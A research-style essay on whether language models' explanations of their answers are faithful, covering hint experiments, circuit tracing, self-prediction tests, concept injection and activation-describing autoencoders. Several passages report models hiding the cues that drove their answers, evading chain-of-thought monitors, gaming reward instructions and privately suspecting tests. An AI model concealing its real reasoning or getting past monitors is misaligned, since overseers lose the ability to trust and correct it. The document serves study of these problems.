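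The changed answers are harder to interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed "ends in 6", the model answered 98, as though both final digits were 9. But when they suppressed "ends in 9", it answered 91, when by the same reasoning it should have answered 92. They warn against reading too much into such numbers. The 98 would not be evidence against carrying in any case, since someone who carries would also get 98 from 39 + 59.

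A better test would replace the table entry for 6 and 9 with one that needs no carrying, such as the entry for 1 and 2. If the model carried, the tens digit would fall to 8 and the answer would be 83. If the tens digit comes from a separate estimate near 92, the answer should be 93. Without that test, the main evidence against carrying is that the estimate remained when the researchers suppressed the last digits.

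The graph may still leave something out, such as a weak carrying step hidden in the error terms or in the attention that the researchers copied without explaining. Across many pairs of features, the influence calculated from graphs correlated at 0.72 with the effect of switching features off in the original model, but the substitute model's response to a change drifted further from the original's with each layer. Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs give satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are successes. The addition case therefore shows that a model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, but not how often this happens.

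### A method or a report

One could defend the model's explanation by saying that it was not meant as a report of the mechanism. A teacher who asks a pupil "How did you get that?" often just wants to see a valid method. Carrying is a valid method that gives 95, and anyone can check it. We also don't expect people to describe their neurons when they explain a sum, so it may seem unfair to expect a model to describe its features.

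The comparison with neurons doesn't help much, because we can describe the model's strategy in everyday terms. A person could easily say, "It's ninety-something and it ends in 5." The model instead wrote that it had carried a 1, which correctly justifies the answer but is a false account of how it got the tens digit.

The two accounts also predict different mistakes. Someone who carries may forget the 1 and be out by ten, but only in sums that need a carry. A model that combines an estimate with a last digit could make the same error in 32 + 53, which needs no carry, and answer 75 instead of 85 if its estimate slipped below 80. Anyone who relied on the model's explanation to decide which sums to check would skip this one.

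*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) offers a more careful version of the defence. It recommends treating self-explanations as arguments for people to assess, not as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. A medical model, for instance, could set out the evidence for and against each diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. The paper also says that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". That is too strict for our sum, since a reader who has checked the carrying can safely accept 95 however the model arrived at it. But it is right for auditing decisions a model has already made, another use the paper proposes. An auditor needs to know what the decision depended on, and she can't learn that from a good argument for it, just as Magda's colleagues couldn't learn from Ada's experience why Magda had hired her.

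### A hint that changed the answers

The defence is harder to maintain when the model's answer is wrong and researchers know what caused it. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that models' written reasoning could leave out a planted bias that had driven the answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found that models trained to reason at length in most cases did not mention the hints they had used. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) planted a similar hint and asked models to explain their answers afterwards.

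The test used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Each question followed a sentence claiming that a "domain expert" had concluded that a certain option was correct. The expert was always wrong. The models also answered every question without this sentence, so if X is the option that the hint names, the effect of the hint is

P(answer X | hint) − P(answer X | no hint).

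| Model | Rise in answers matching the hint (percentage points) | Explanations that named the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 | at most 1.8% |

In the first three models, the hint raised the share of answers choosing the hinted option from about 22 per cent to well over 80 per cent. Herrewijnen and colleagues object to many tests of this kind because language models are so sensitive to wording that removing a comma can change an answer. But a change like that would scatter the answers among the options instead of moving them towards the hinted one.

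Eftekharizadeh checked the low rates of mention by reading every apparent mention and searching the remaining explanations for any that the software had missed. There were eight such misses among 8,464 explanations. Seven of them broke off just before naming the expert, because the explanations stopped after 48 tokens. Longer explanations might therefore have named the hint more often. The models are also small by current standards, and the Qwen models had their extended reasoning switched off.

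Even the 6.43 per cent for Qwen3-8B overstates how often the model reported following the hint. It mentioned the hint in 16.7 per cent of cases where it rejected the expert's answer, but in only 3.1 per cent of cases where it followed that answer.

Even if the models, too, were justifying their answers rather than reporting what had caused them, that doesn't explain why they left out the expert's opinion. Unlike the position of a pair of stockings, an expert's opinion is a respectable reason for choosing an answer, so a model that was only giving a justification could have cited it. The prompt did encourage justification, since it included a question about why the model had chosen the option and ended with the word "Because". The chosen option was also wrong, so any argument for it from the original question must contain a mistake.

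### Present, recoverable and used

When a model explains its answer without mentioning the hint, it may be working backwards from the answer without using the hint, or it may be using the hint without naming it. Both would produce the same text, so reading more explanations would not show which is happening. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked inside the models.

Information about the hint is present if it is anywhere in what the model processes while explaining, and it is, because the sentence about the expert is still in the prompt. The information is recoverable if a researcher can tell from the activations which option the hint named. It is causally used only if changing it changes the explanation. In the toy network with three units, anyone could have recovered the input from unit a, but unit a did not affect the output.

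To recover the information, Eftekharizadeh compared a model's activations when the hint named one option and when it named another, and fitted a pattern v to the difference. In the three main models, these patterns accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation in the differences on new questions. The figure was also 94 per cent for the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, although the hint changed its answers less than half as often as those of Llama-3.2-3B. How well a researcher can recover the hint is therefore a poor guide to how much the hint influences the model.

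The test of causal use was to erase the pattern. If h is the model's activation and v has length 1, erasing means replacing h with

h − (h · v)v,

which removes the part of h that lies along v and leaves the rest alone. Eftekharizadeh then measured how far this shifted the probabilities for the next word of the explanation, on a scale where 1 is the shift from actually changing the hint. In Llama-3.2-3B the result was 0.0028. This is tiny, but its 95 per cent interval ran from 0.0022 to 0.0035, so it was probably not zero. It was also larger than the effect of erasing a random pattern typical of the model's activations.

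That looks like evidence that the explanation used the hint, but a stricter control undermined it. Eftekharizadeh scrambled the labels that recorded which option each hint had named and fitted a new pattern in exactly the same way. Like a placebo, the new pattern went through the whole procedure without the supposed active ingredient, in this case the identity of the hint. Erasing it reproduced 61 to 76 per cent of the original effect. If we take 70 per cent, the part that depends on the hint's identity is

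0.0028 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.00084,

or less than a tenth of one per cent of the effect of changing the hint. Under a rule fixed in advance, the scrambled pattern had to account for reliably less than half of the effect, so the result failed. The control is not perfect, because scrambling the labels also changes which options the procedure compares with each other.

Another test copied activations from the point where the model answered into the point where it explained its answer. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on the measure used. The shift was nearly the same, 0.189, when the activations came from a run in which the hint had named a different option, so the effect hardly depended on which option the hint named.

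Llama-3.2-1B passed the criterion once, when Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern for one hint with the pattern for another. But the swap changed the activations about three times as much as the scrambled control and about twelve times as much as the random one. A larger edit could easily have a larger effect, whatever information it carried.

Eftekharizadeh concludes that the explanations' access to the hint is "not established", but does not rule it out. The main test changed one pattern at one place in the network and measured the effect on one word. The hint could have worked through another part of the network, or in a form that no single pattern captures. Tomás Ryan's work with mice is a good reason for this caution, since the mice seemed to have lost a memory until the researchers activated the right cells.

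Even a clear pass would have left open whether the model had registered why it chose its answer. The answer stayed the same while the hint changed, so that the expert agreed with the answer in one case and disagreed in the other. A model might have passed by responding only to the disagreement.

Causal use would not be enough for faithfulness either, because a model can use the hint to produce an explanation that never mentions it. Conversely, a model could name the hint correctly by reading the prompt and guessing that experts are persuasive, much as the outsiders in Nisbett and Bellows's study guessed what would influence a rating. Researchers try to rule out such guesses by asking models to predict their own behaviour or to report states planted inside them.

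### Training on what a model writes

The models in the hint experiment explained themselves afterwards, but many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer. Developers monitor this reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. The blogger thezvi writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google rates this monitoring among its most effective safety techniques. Reasoning written beforehand may seem more trustworthy than a later explanation, since the model can use it to reach the answer.

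Training can make a model's written reasoning less trustworthy. If developers penalise a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by giving up the shortcut or by taking it without saying so. Developers could not tell which had happened just from seeing fewer mentions. thezvi warns that training directly on written reasoning risks destroying its usefulness for monitoring.

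Such a penalty could remove a useful sign without changing its cause, like a painkiller for a headache caused by L-DOPA. The developers would then have gained some control over what the model wrote but become less able to predict what it would do. Nobody could excuse the model for leaving out its shortcuts on the grounds that it was justifying its answer rather than reporting how it reached it, because nobody would have asked for a justification, and the reasoning is useful for monitoring only as a record of how the model did the work.

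Google says in its safety report, quoted by thezvi, that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It does use what the monitors find to make its training environments harder to exploit, and thezvi's impression is that such indirect uses have not yet done monitoring much harm. But developers can also expose a model's written reasoning to training by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (CoT means chain of thought, or written reasoning) describes a technical error that exposed about 8 per cent of Claude Mythos's reasoning to the reward function, the part of training that scores a model's performance. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Such exposure can let training change what a model writes, but does not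 by itself show that the reasoning became less faithful.

Written reasoning is probably most reliable when the model can't do the task without it. thezvi notes that Gemini 4 Argon can often get past a monitor of its reasoning when it has a motive to, but does worse on hard tasks when it does so. If concealing its reasoning makes the model get more answers wrong, then the reasoning it normally writes helps it reach its answers, which is better evidence of faithfulness than how convincing the reasoning sounds. On easy tasks the model can leave out the real cause with little loss of accuracy, as Haiku could when it added 36 and 59 before anyone asked it how.

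## Tests of whether language models know their own workings

Tracing a circuit or planting a hint can show that a particular explanation is false, but only where researchers can establish what caused the answer. To judge explanations more generally, they have built tests on four ideas of what a self-explanation should do: help someone else predict the model, contain knowledge that an outsider lacks, depend on the model's internal state, or hold enough information to rebuild that state. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another.

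### Helping someone else predict the model

Suppose a model says a patient has heart disease and gives his age as the reason. An observer who believes this explanation should expect a different answer about a similar but much younger patient. Simulatability is the degree to which an observer can use a model's explanations to predict its other answers. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) used it to measure how faithful explanations are.

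They had a model answer a question and explain its answer. A second model, the predictor, saw the question and the answer and guessed what the first model would say about a similar case. It guessed once without the explanation and once with it. If A₀ is the share of correct guesses without explanations and A₁ the share with them, the normalised simulatability gain is

(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀).

The denominator is the share of guesses that were wrong without explanations. If the predictor gets 80 cases out of 100 right without explanations and 86 with them, the gain is 0.06/0.20 = 0.30, so the explanations removed 30 per cent of its mistakes. An improvement from 60 to 66 would give only 0.15, because there were more mistakes to remove. The gain is zero if the explanations didn't help and negative if they made the predictions worse.

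Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases. The cases came from seven existing datasets on subjects such as diabetes, employees who might resign, and moral dilemmas. The two cases in each pair differed in at most two features. Taking both from real data avoided the medically impossible patients that a program can produce by altering one detail at a time.

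With five predictors, the average gain ranged from 11.0 per cent for the worst model to 36.5 per cent for the best. The average gain was 42.8 per cent for diabetes but only 6.0 per cent for moral dilemmas. A perfect score is impossible because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Even a predictor that knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would have scored 77.8 per cent, whereas the explanations achieved 35.6 per cent.

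Some explanations misled the predictors. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it kept going and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to let it keep going, explaining that it would avoid active measures when the numbers were equal. Despite this explanation, it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and the women, so the men would die in both versions. In about 5 to 15 per cent of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors guessed wrongly after reading the explanation.

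A high gain shows that the explanations lead to correct predictions, which is useful whatever the mechanism, but it doesn't show that they describe the mechanism. Someone who believed Claude 3.5 Haiku's false account of carrying the 1 would still predict nearly all of its sums correctly. The result also depends on which features vary, because an explanation that omits a cause won't lead to wrong predictions as long as that cause stays the same.

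Any sensible explanation might help the predictor, whoever wrote it. Mayne and colleagues tested this by replacing each explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. Models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. But the borrowed explanations produced most of the gain (for the GPT-5 family, 31.7 per cent, compared with 35.9 per cent for the models' own), so most of the benefit doesn't require self-knowledge.

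The remaining advantage is small, and some of it may come from reasoning that a model wrote before answering, which an outsider could not consult. But the Gemma 3 models don't write such reasoning and still had an advantage, although it was the smallest of any family.

### Beating an outsider

Replacing the explanations made this a test of privileged access, like Nisbett and Wilson's comparison of participants with outside observers. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) made the same kind of comparison for models' general tendencies and got a much less favourable result.

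The researchers used nine tests of behaviour, such as whether a model lies under pressure, exploits flaws in how a task is scored, or gives up a correct answer when the user objects. Each test covered many situations. In the test where the user objects, the situations were academic subjects, and the researchers measured how often a model gave up its correct answer in each. They then asked for predictions of these rates and correlated the predictions with the actual rates. The study covered nine underlying models, three of them both with and without extended reasoning.

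| Source of the prediction | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, from its own record in other situations | 0.19 |
| A different model, from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, from the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, asked about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, averaged, from the same questions | 0.35 |

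Other models' self-descriptions therefore predicted a model's behaviour better than its own did. The comparison between 0.35 and 0.24 slightly favours the other models, because averaging their answers removes some of their random errors. But when another analysis compared models one at a time, a model's answers correlated only slightly more strongly with its own behaviour (0.27) than with other models' behaviour (0.25).

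A model can only have special knowledge of itself if it differs from other models. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the measurable variation in each test was specific to the model. The share was only about 4 per cent for the difficulty of academic subjects, because models mostly struggle with the same subjects, but about 97 per cent when AI agents had to follow a policy. On the two policy tests, models' predictions about themselves matched their own behaviour more closely than their predictions about agents in general did (0.11 and 0.22, against −0.09 and 0.02). But the average of other models' self-predictions matched it more closely still on the first test (0.24) and about as closely on the second (0.21).

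Asking models about themselves did consistently make their estimates more favourable. They put their own rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points below the rates for AI agents in general, and predicted that they would do better than those agents on a given subject. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that a model's account of what it would do is mostly a theory of AI assistants, probably learned from text about them, with a bias in the model's favour. Larger models seemed to have a better theory of AI assistants without knowing themselves any better, though the data could not rule out a small improvement in self-knowledge.

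The two studies can both be right, because they tested different things. Mayne and colleagues had models explain an answer about a case they had been given, while Blandfort and Pawar asked models about a rate across many situations. They suggest that no single run through the network represents such a rate, because it exists only as a pattern across many runs. The people who reported how they chose homes could remember some of their choices, but a model normally has no memory of its other conversations. When Blandfort and Pawar supplied the record, an outsider used it better than the model did.

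### Training a model to describe itself

Ordinary training does little to reward a model for learning about itself, so some researchers have trained models to do so. In 2025, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues taught models to make choices, such as which flat or loan to take, using randomly generated weights for features like quiet surroundings. The models could report these weights fairly accurately, and they could not have inferred random weights from general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Training the models on correct reports also improved their accounts of other decisions.

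Blandfort and Pawar also trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour. The models got better at predicting what they had been trained to predict, but the improvement didn't carry over widely to other behaviours. The training also changed how the models behaved, so each was partly describing how it had behaved before the training.

Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, gave a model multiple-choice questions with a hint and asked how its answer would change without the hint. If the original model answers A with the hint and B without it, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would change the answer from A to B. They trained the model on many such explanations, all based on its original behaviour. The model's behaviour changed slightly during training, despite a penalty for behaving differently from before.

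Suppose the trained model answers B with or without the hint. It will report that the hint changes its answer if it is repeating what it learned, but that the answer stays at B if it is describing its current behaviour. When its old and new behaviour called for different explanations, as here, the model described its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time. The figure was 82 per cent for judging whether someone in a story had behaved badly, and 63 per cent for refusing requests. Without the penalty, the model described its old behaviour more accurately than its new behaviour.

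Guo and colleagues then copied activations from one question into another at many places in the network. The places where this shifted the answer also tended to be where it shifted the explanation, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 in a model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the model trained with the penalty explained its answers using some of the same processing that produced them. Haiku apparently did not do this when it described its addition.

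The task was easy in an important respect, because the question named the hint and the model never had to discover that a hint had influenced it.

Training can also improve a model's score without giving it any self-knowledge. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, treat self-description as consistency between what a model does and what it says it does, and point out that developers can achieve this by changing either the description or the behaviour. A model that always did what it said would pass a test of self-prediction, much as someone can correctly predict that she will be at a meeting because she intends to keep her promise to attend. Changing the behaviour is just as useful for many purposes, but it is a form of control. Guo and colleagues penalised changes in behaviour, which makes this a less likely explanation of their results but doesn't quite rule it out.

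### Planting a concept

A model can be right about its own behaviour by guessing well, without access to its inner state. In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic devised a test in which the prompt contains nothing that would help a model guess. The test uses concept injection. Researchers find a pattern for a concept, such as bread, by subtracting the model's activations on a neutral prompt from its activations on a prompt about the concept. They then add this pattern to the model's activations while asking it about its own state.

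The model reads that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on half the trials. It then has to say whether it detects one and, if so, what it is about. The prompt is the same with or without an injection, so any reliable difference between the answers must come from the change to the activations.

Naming the injected concept correctly is weaker evidence than it seems, because steering a model towards bread makes it more likely to mention bread anyway. Reporting that there was an injection is stronger evidence because, as *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) discusses, a pattern for bread has no direct connection to the idea of an injected thought.

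*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When the concept was injected at the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 53.9 per cent of its coherent answers and Llama in 31.7 per cent. At the best layer for naming, Qwen gave the right concept only 13.9 per cent of the time and Llama 12.9 per cent. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, but Qwen had only 30 such trials, so its true rate of false alarms could have been almost 10 per cent.

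An injection might make a model more inclined to say yes to any question. It had little such effect on questions with an obvious answer. On questions more like the original, however, the models were as likely at many layers to report an injection in another model as in themselves. Even at one of the better layers, Qwen said 29 per cent of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and agreed 16.3 per cent of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At the better layers it reported its own injections more often than it said yes to any of these other questions, so a bias towards yes does not explain the whole effect. The raw rate of 53.9 per cent still probably overstates how often Qwen detected an injection.

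Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 3,542 were "apple". This looks like its default answer, since Qwen gives "apple" a probability of 97 per cent when simply told to name a word. If the models had partial access to the concept, we might expect near misses, such as "flour" for "bread". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can detect that something unusual has happened but cannot identify what, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their choices.

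Further experiments separated detecting an injected concept from naming it. When the researchers put the right word into the conversation beforehand, naming improved more than detection at every layer. When they stopped the injection before the model began to answer, detection hardly changed but models mentioned the concept much less often, at least when the injection was in later layers. Wrong guesses typically came about 12 words into the answer, and correct ones about 15 to 43 words in. Qwen seems to have said "apple" unless the steering had time to push it towards the injected word. Macar and colleagues found that separate circuits, in different layers, handle detection and naming.

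This account fits less well with the results between layers 20 and 40, which include the best layer for detection. There, stopping the injection early made no significant difference to how often Qwen mentioned the concept. Traces of the injection persist in what the network has stored from the prompt, and might steer the answer without the model recognising them. The experiment can't distinguish this from a small amount of real access to the content.

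Models may also detect more than they report. When they wrongly answered that there was no injection, their middle layers often favoured "yes" 10 to 1,000 times more strongly than without one, before later layers suppressed it. But detecting an injection without identifying the concept is of limited use for explaining behaviour, because a model would have to identify which state made the difference to its answer. An injected concept is also a very unnatural state, and Lederman and Mahowald accept that models may know about their ordinary states, such as preferences, in some other way.

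### From activation to text and back

Another approach is to have a second network describe a model's internal states. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained such networks for several Claude models. The second network starts out as a copy of the model under study, but the model itself doesn't write the descriptions, so they are not strictly self-explanations.

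The researchers run ordinary text through the model and record its activation at one point, usually about two thirds of the way through its layers. A copy of the model, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. Another copy, the reconstructor, reads only those paragraphs and tries to produce the original activation. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* calls this a round trip. If h is the activation and h′ the reconstruction, the error is the squared distance |h − h′|², and the score is

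1 − (average error) / (average error from always guessing the mean activation).

If guessing the mean gives an error of 0.50 and the reconstructor's error is 0.15, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that lead to a small error and adjusts the reconstructor's weights to reduce that error.

A description can score well even if it is false or not in English. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries in which Claude Opus 4.5 suggests what a model would be thinking about at a given point in the text. This gives a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to its initial style.

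The descriptions have led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the model had inferred that the user's first language was Russian. The researchers therefore looked for faulty training data and found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer was still in the original language.

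Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions are related to what the model does next. They gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, in which someone sees a carrot and has to grab it. The model usually finished the couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the end of the first line already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers replaced the rabbit with a mouse throughout the description and changed related words. They ran both versions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and steered the model with the difference. The model then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

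Putting "mouse" into the description might simply have made the model more likely to write that word. A second experiment avoids this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but hidden instructions rewarded even ones, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it had without steering, and more often than when they steered it with a random pattern. The description had therefore helped them find something that affected the choice, but the behaviour was fragile, and they could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

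Many claims in the descriptions are false. Those for the couplet, for example, quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several points in a text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, the descriptions of Opus 4.6 were correct on themes about 64 per cent of the time but on details only 24 per cent.

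### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the reconstruction score rewards a description for identifying a state, whether or not it correctly explains what the state does. Suppose a state is described as active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state, and the second explains what it does. If the first part is enough to rebuild the activation, the second can be true, false or missing without affecting the score.

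The experiment on the Alignment Forum trained an autoencoder for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, using deliberately false summaries written by Claude for the first stage. This autoencoder scored 0.68, against 0.70 for one trained in the normal way, although 99.3 per cent of its claims were implausible. One likely reason is that even the false summaries usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. An autoencoder trained only on the paragraph about the last word scored 0.67, so that paragraph was enough to produce nearly all of the score.

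The normal version was not much more truthful. Only 7.6 per cent of its claims were plausible by the end of training, down from 21 per cent at the start. The version for Opus 4.6, a larger model, was far more accurate despite a lower reconstruction score of 0.61, so we can't use reconstruction scores to decide which descriptions to believe.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, measured the same gap by using a reconstructor to pick which of two descriptions came closer to a given activation. It picked correctly in all 320 comparisons where the wrong description belonged to a different activation. When the two descriptions differed by a single false claim, it was correct 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points, that is not reliably better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Denamganaï had to assume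 that the verbaliser's original description was true. Verbalisers get many details wrong, so some of the "true" claims may also have been false, which would make the choice harder.

Part of the problem is mathematical. The reconstructor minimises its average squared error by outputting the average of all the activations that fit the description. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) shows that adding information to the description does not improve the score if this average stays the same. In an invented example, an activation is a single number, and a vague description fits −2, −1, 1 and 2 equally well. The best output is 0, with an average squared error of (4 + 1 + 1 + 4)/4 = 2.5. A better description also says whether the number's size is 1 or 2. The best output is still 0, because −1 and 1 average 0, as do −2 and 2. The squared error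 is 1 half the time and 4 the other half, which again averages 2.5, so the verbaliser gets no extra reward for the more informative description.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims from a description of an activation harmed the activation's reconstruction more than deleting false ones, though the effect was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of those claims were about the text the model was reading, not what the model was doing with it. They add that true claims about a text usually also identify the activation best. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) makes the related point that the reconstruction can depend on the wording of a false claim.

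The editing experiments are harder to dismiss, because they changed the model's behaviour. Šekrst and Geld accept that changing "reward" to "penalty" picked out a state connected to the choice. They deny that this shows the state is a belief about rewards, since a representation of the instructions or a tendency towards certain answers might have responded in the same way. The objection is fair but smaller than their title suggests, because on Woodward's account, someone who knows that changing a state would change the answer can already explain the answer.

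Šekrst and Geld recommend a version of the same experiment as a check. Researchers would edit only the part of a description about what a state does. If the reconstruction stayed the same, they would mark that part as unverified. If it changed, they would steer the model with the difference between the two reconstructions and see whether the model behaved as the description implied. They would also list the identifying and explanatory parts separately in their reports, so that readers didn't mistake a good reconstruction score for support for both.

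The check would be hardest to apply where developers most want to use these tools. Descriptions of Opus 4.6 suggested that it suspected a test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, but its output never mentioned this on seven of those. Making the prompts more realistic generally reduced these signs, as expected if the descriptions were right. Šekrst and Geld object that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would give the same results. Researchers could try to distinguish these explanations by using real requests that look artificial and realistic requests that the model has been told are tests.
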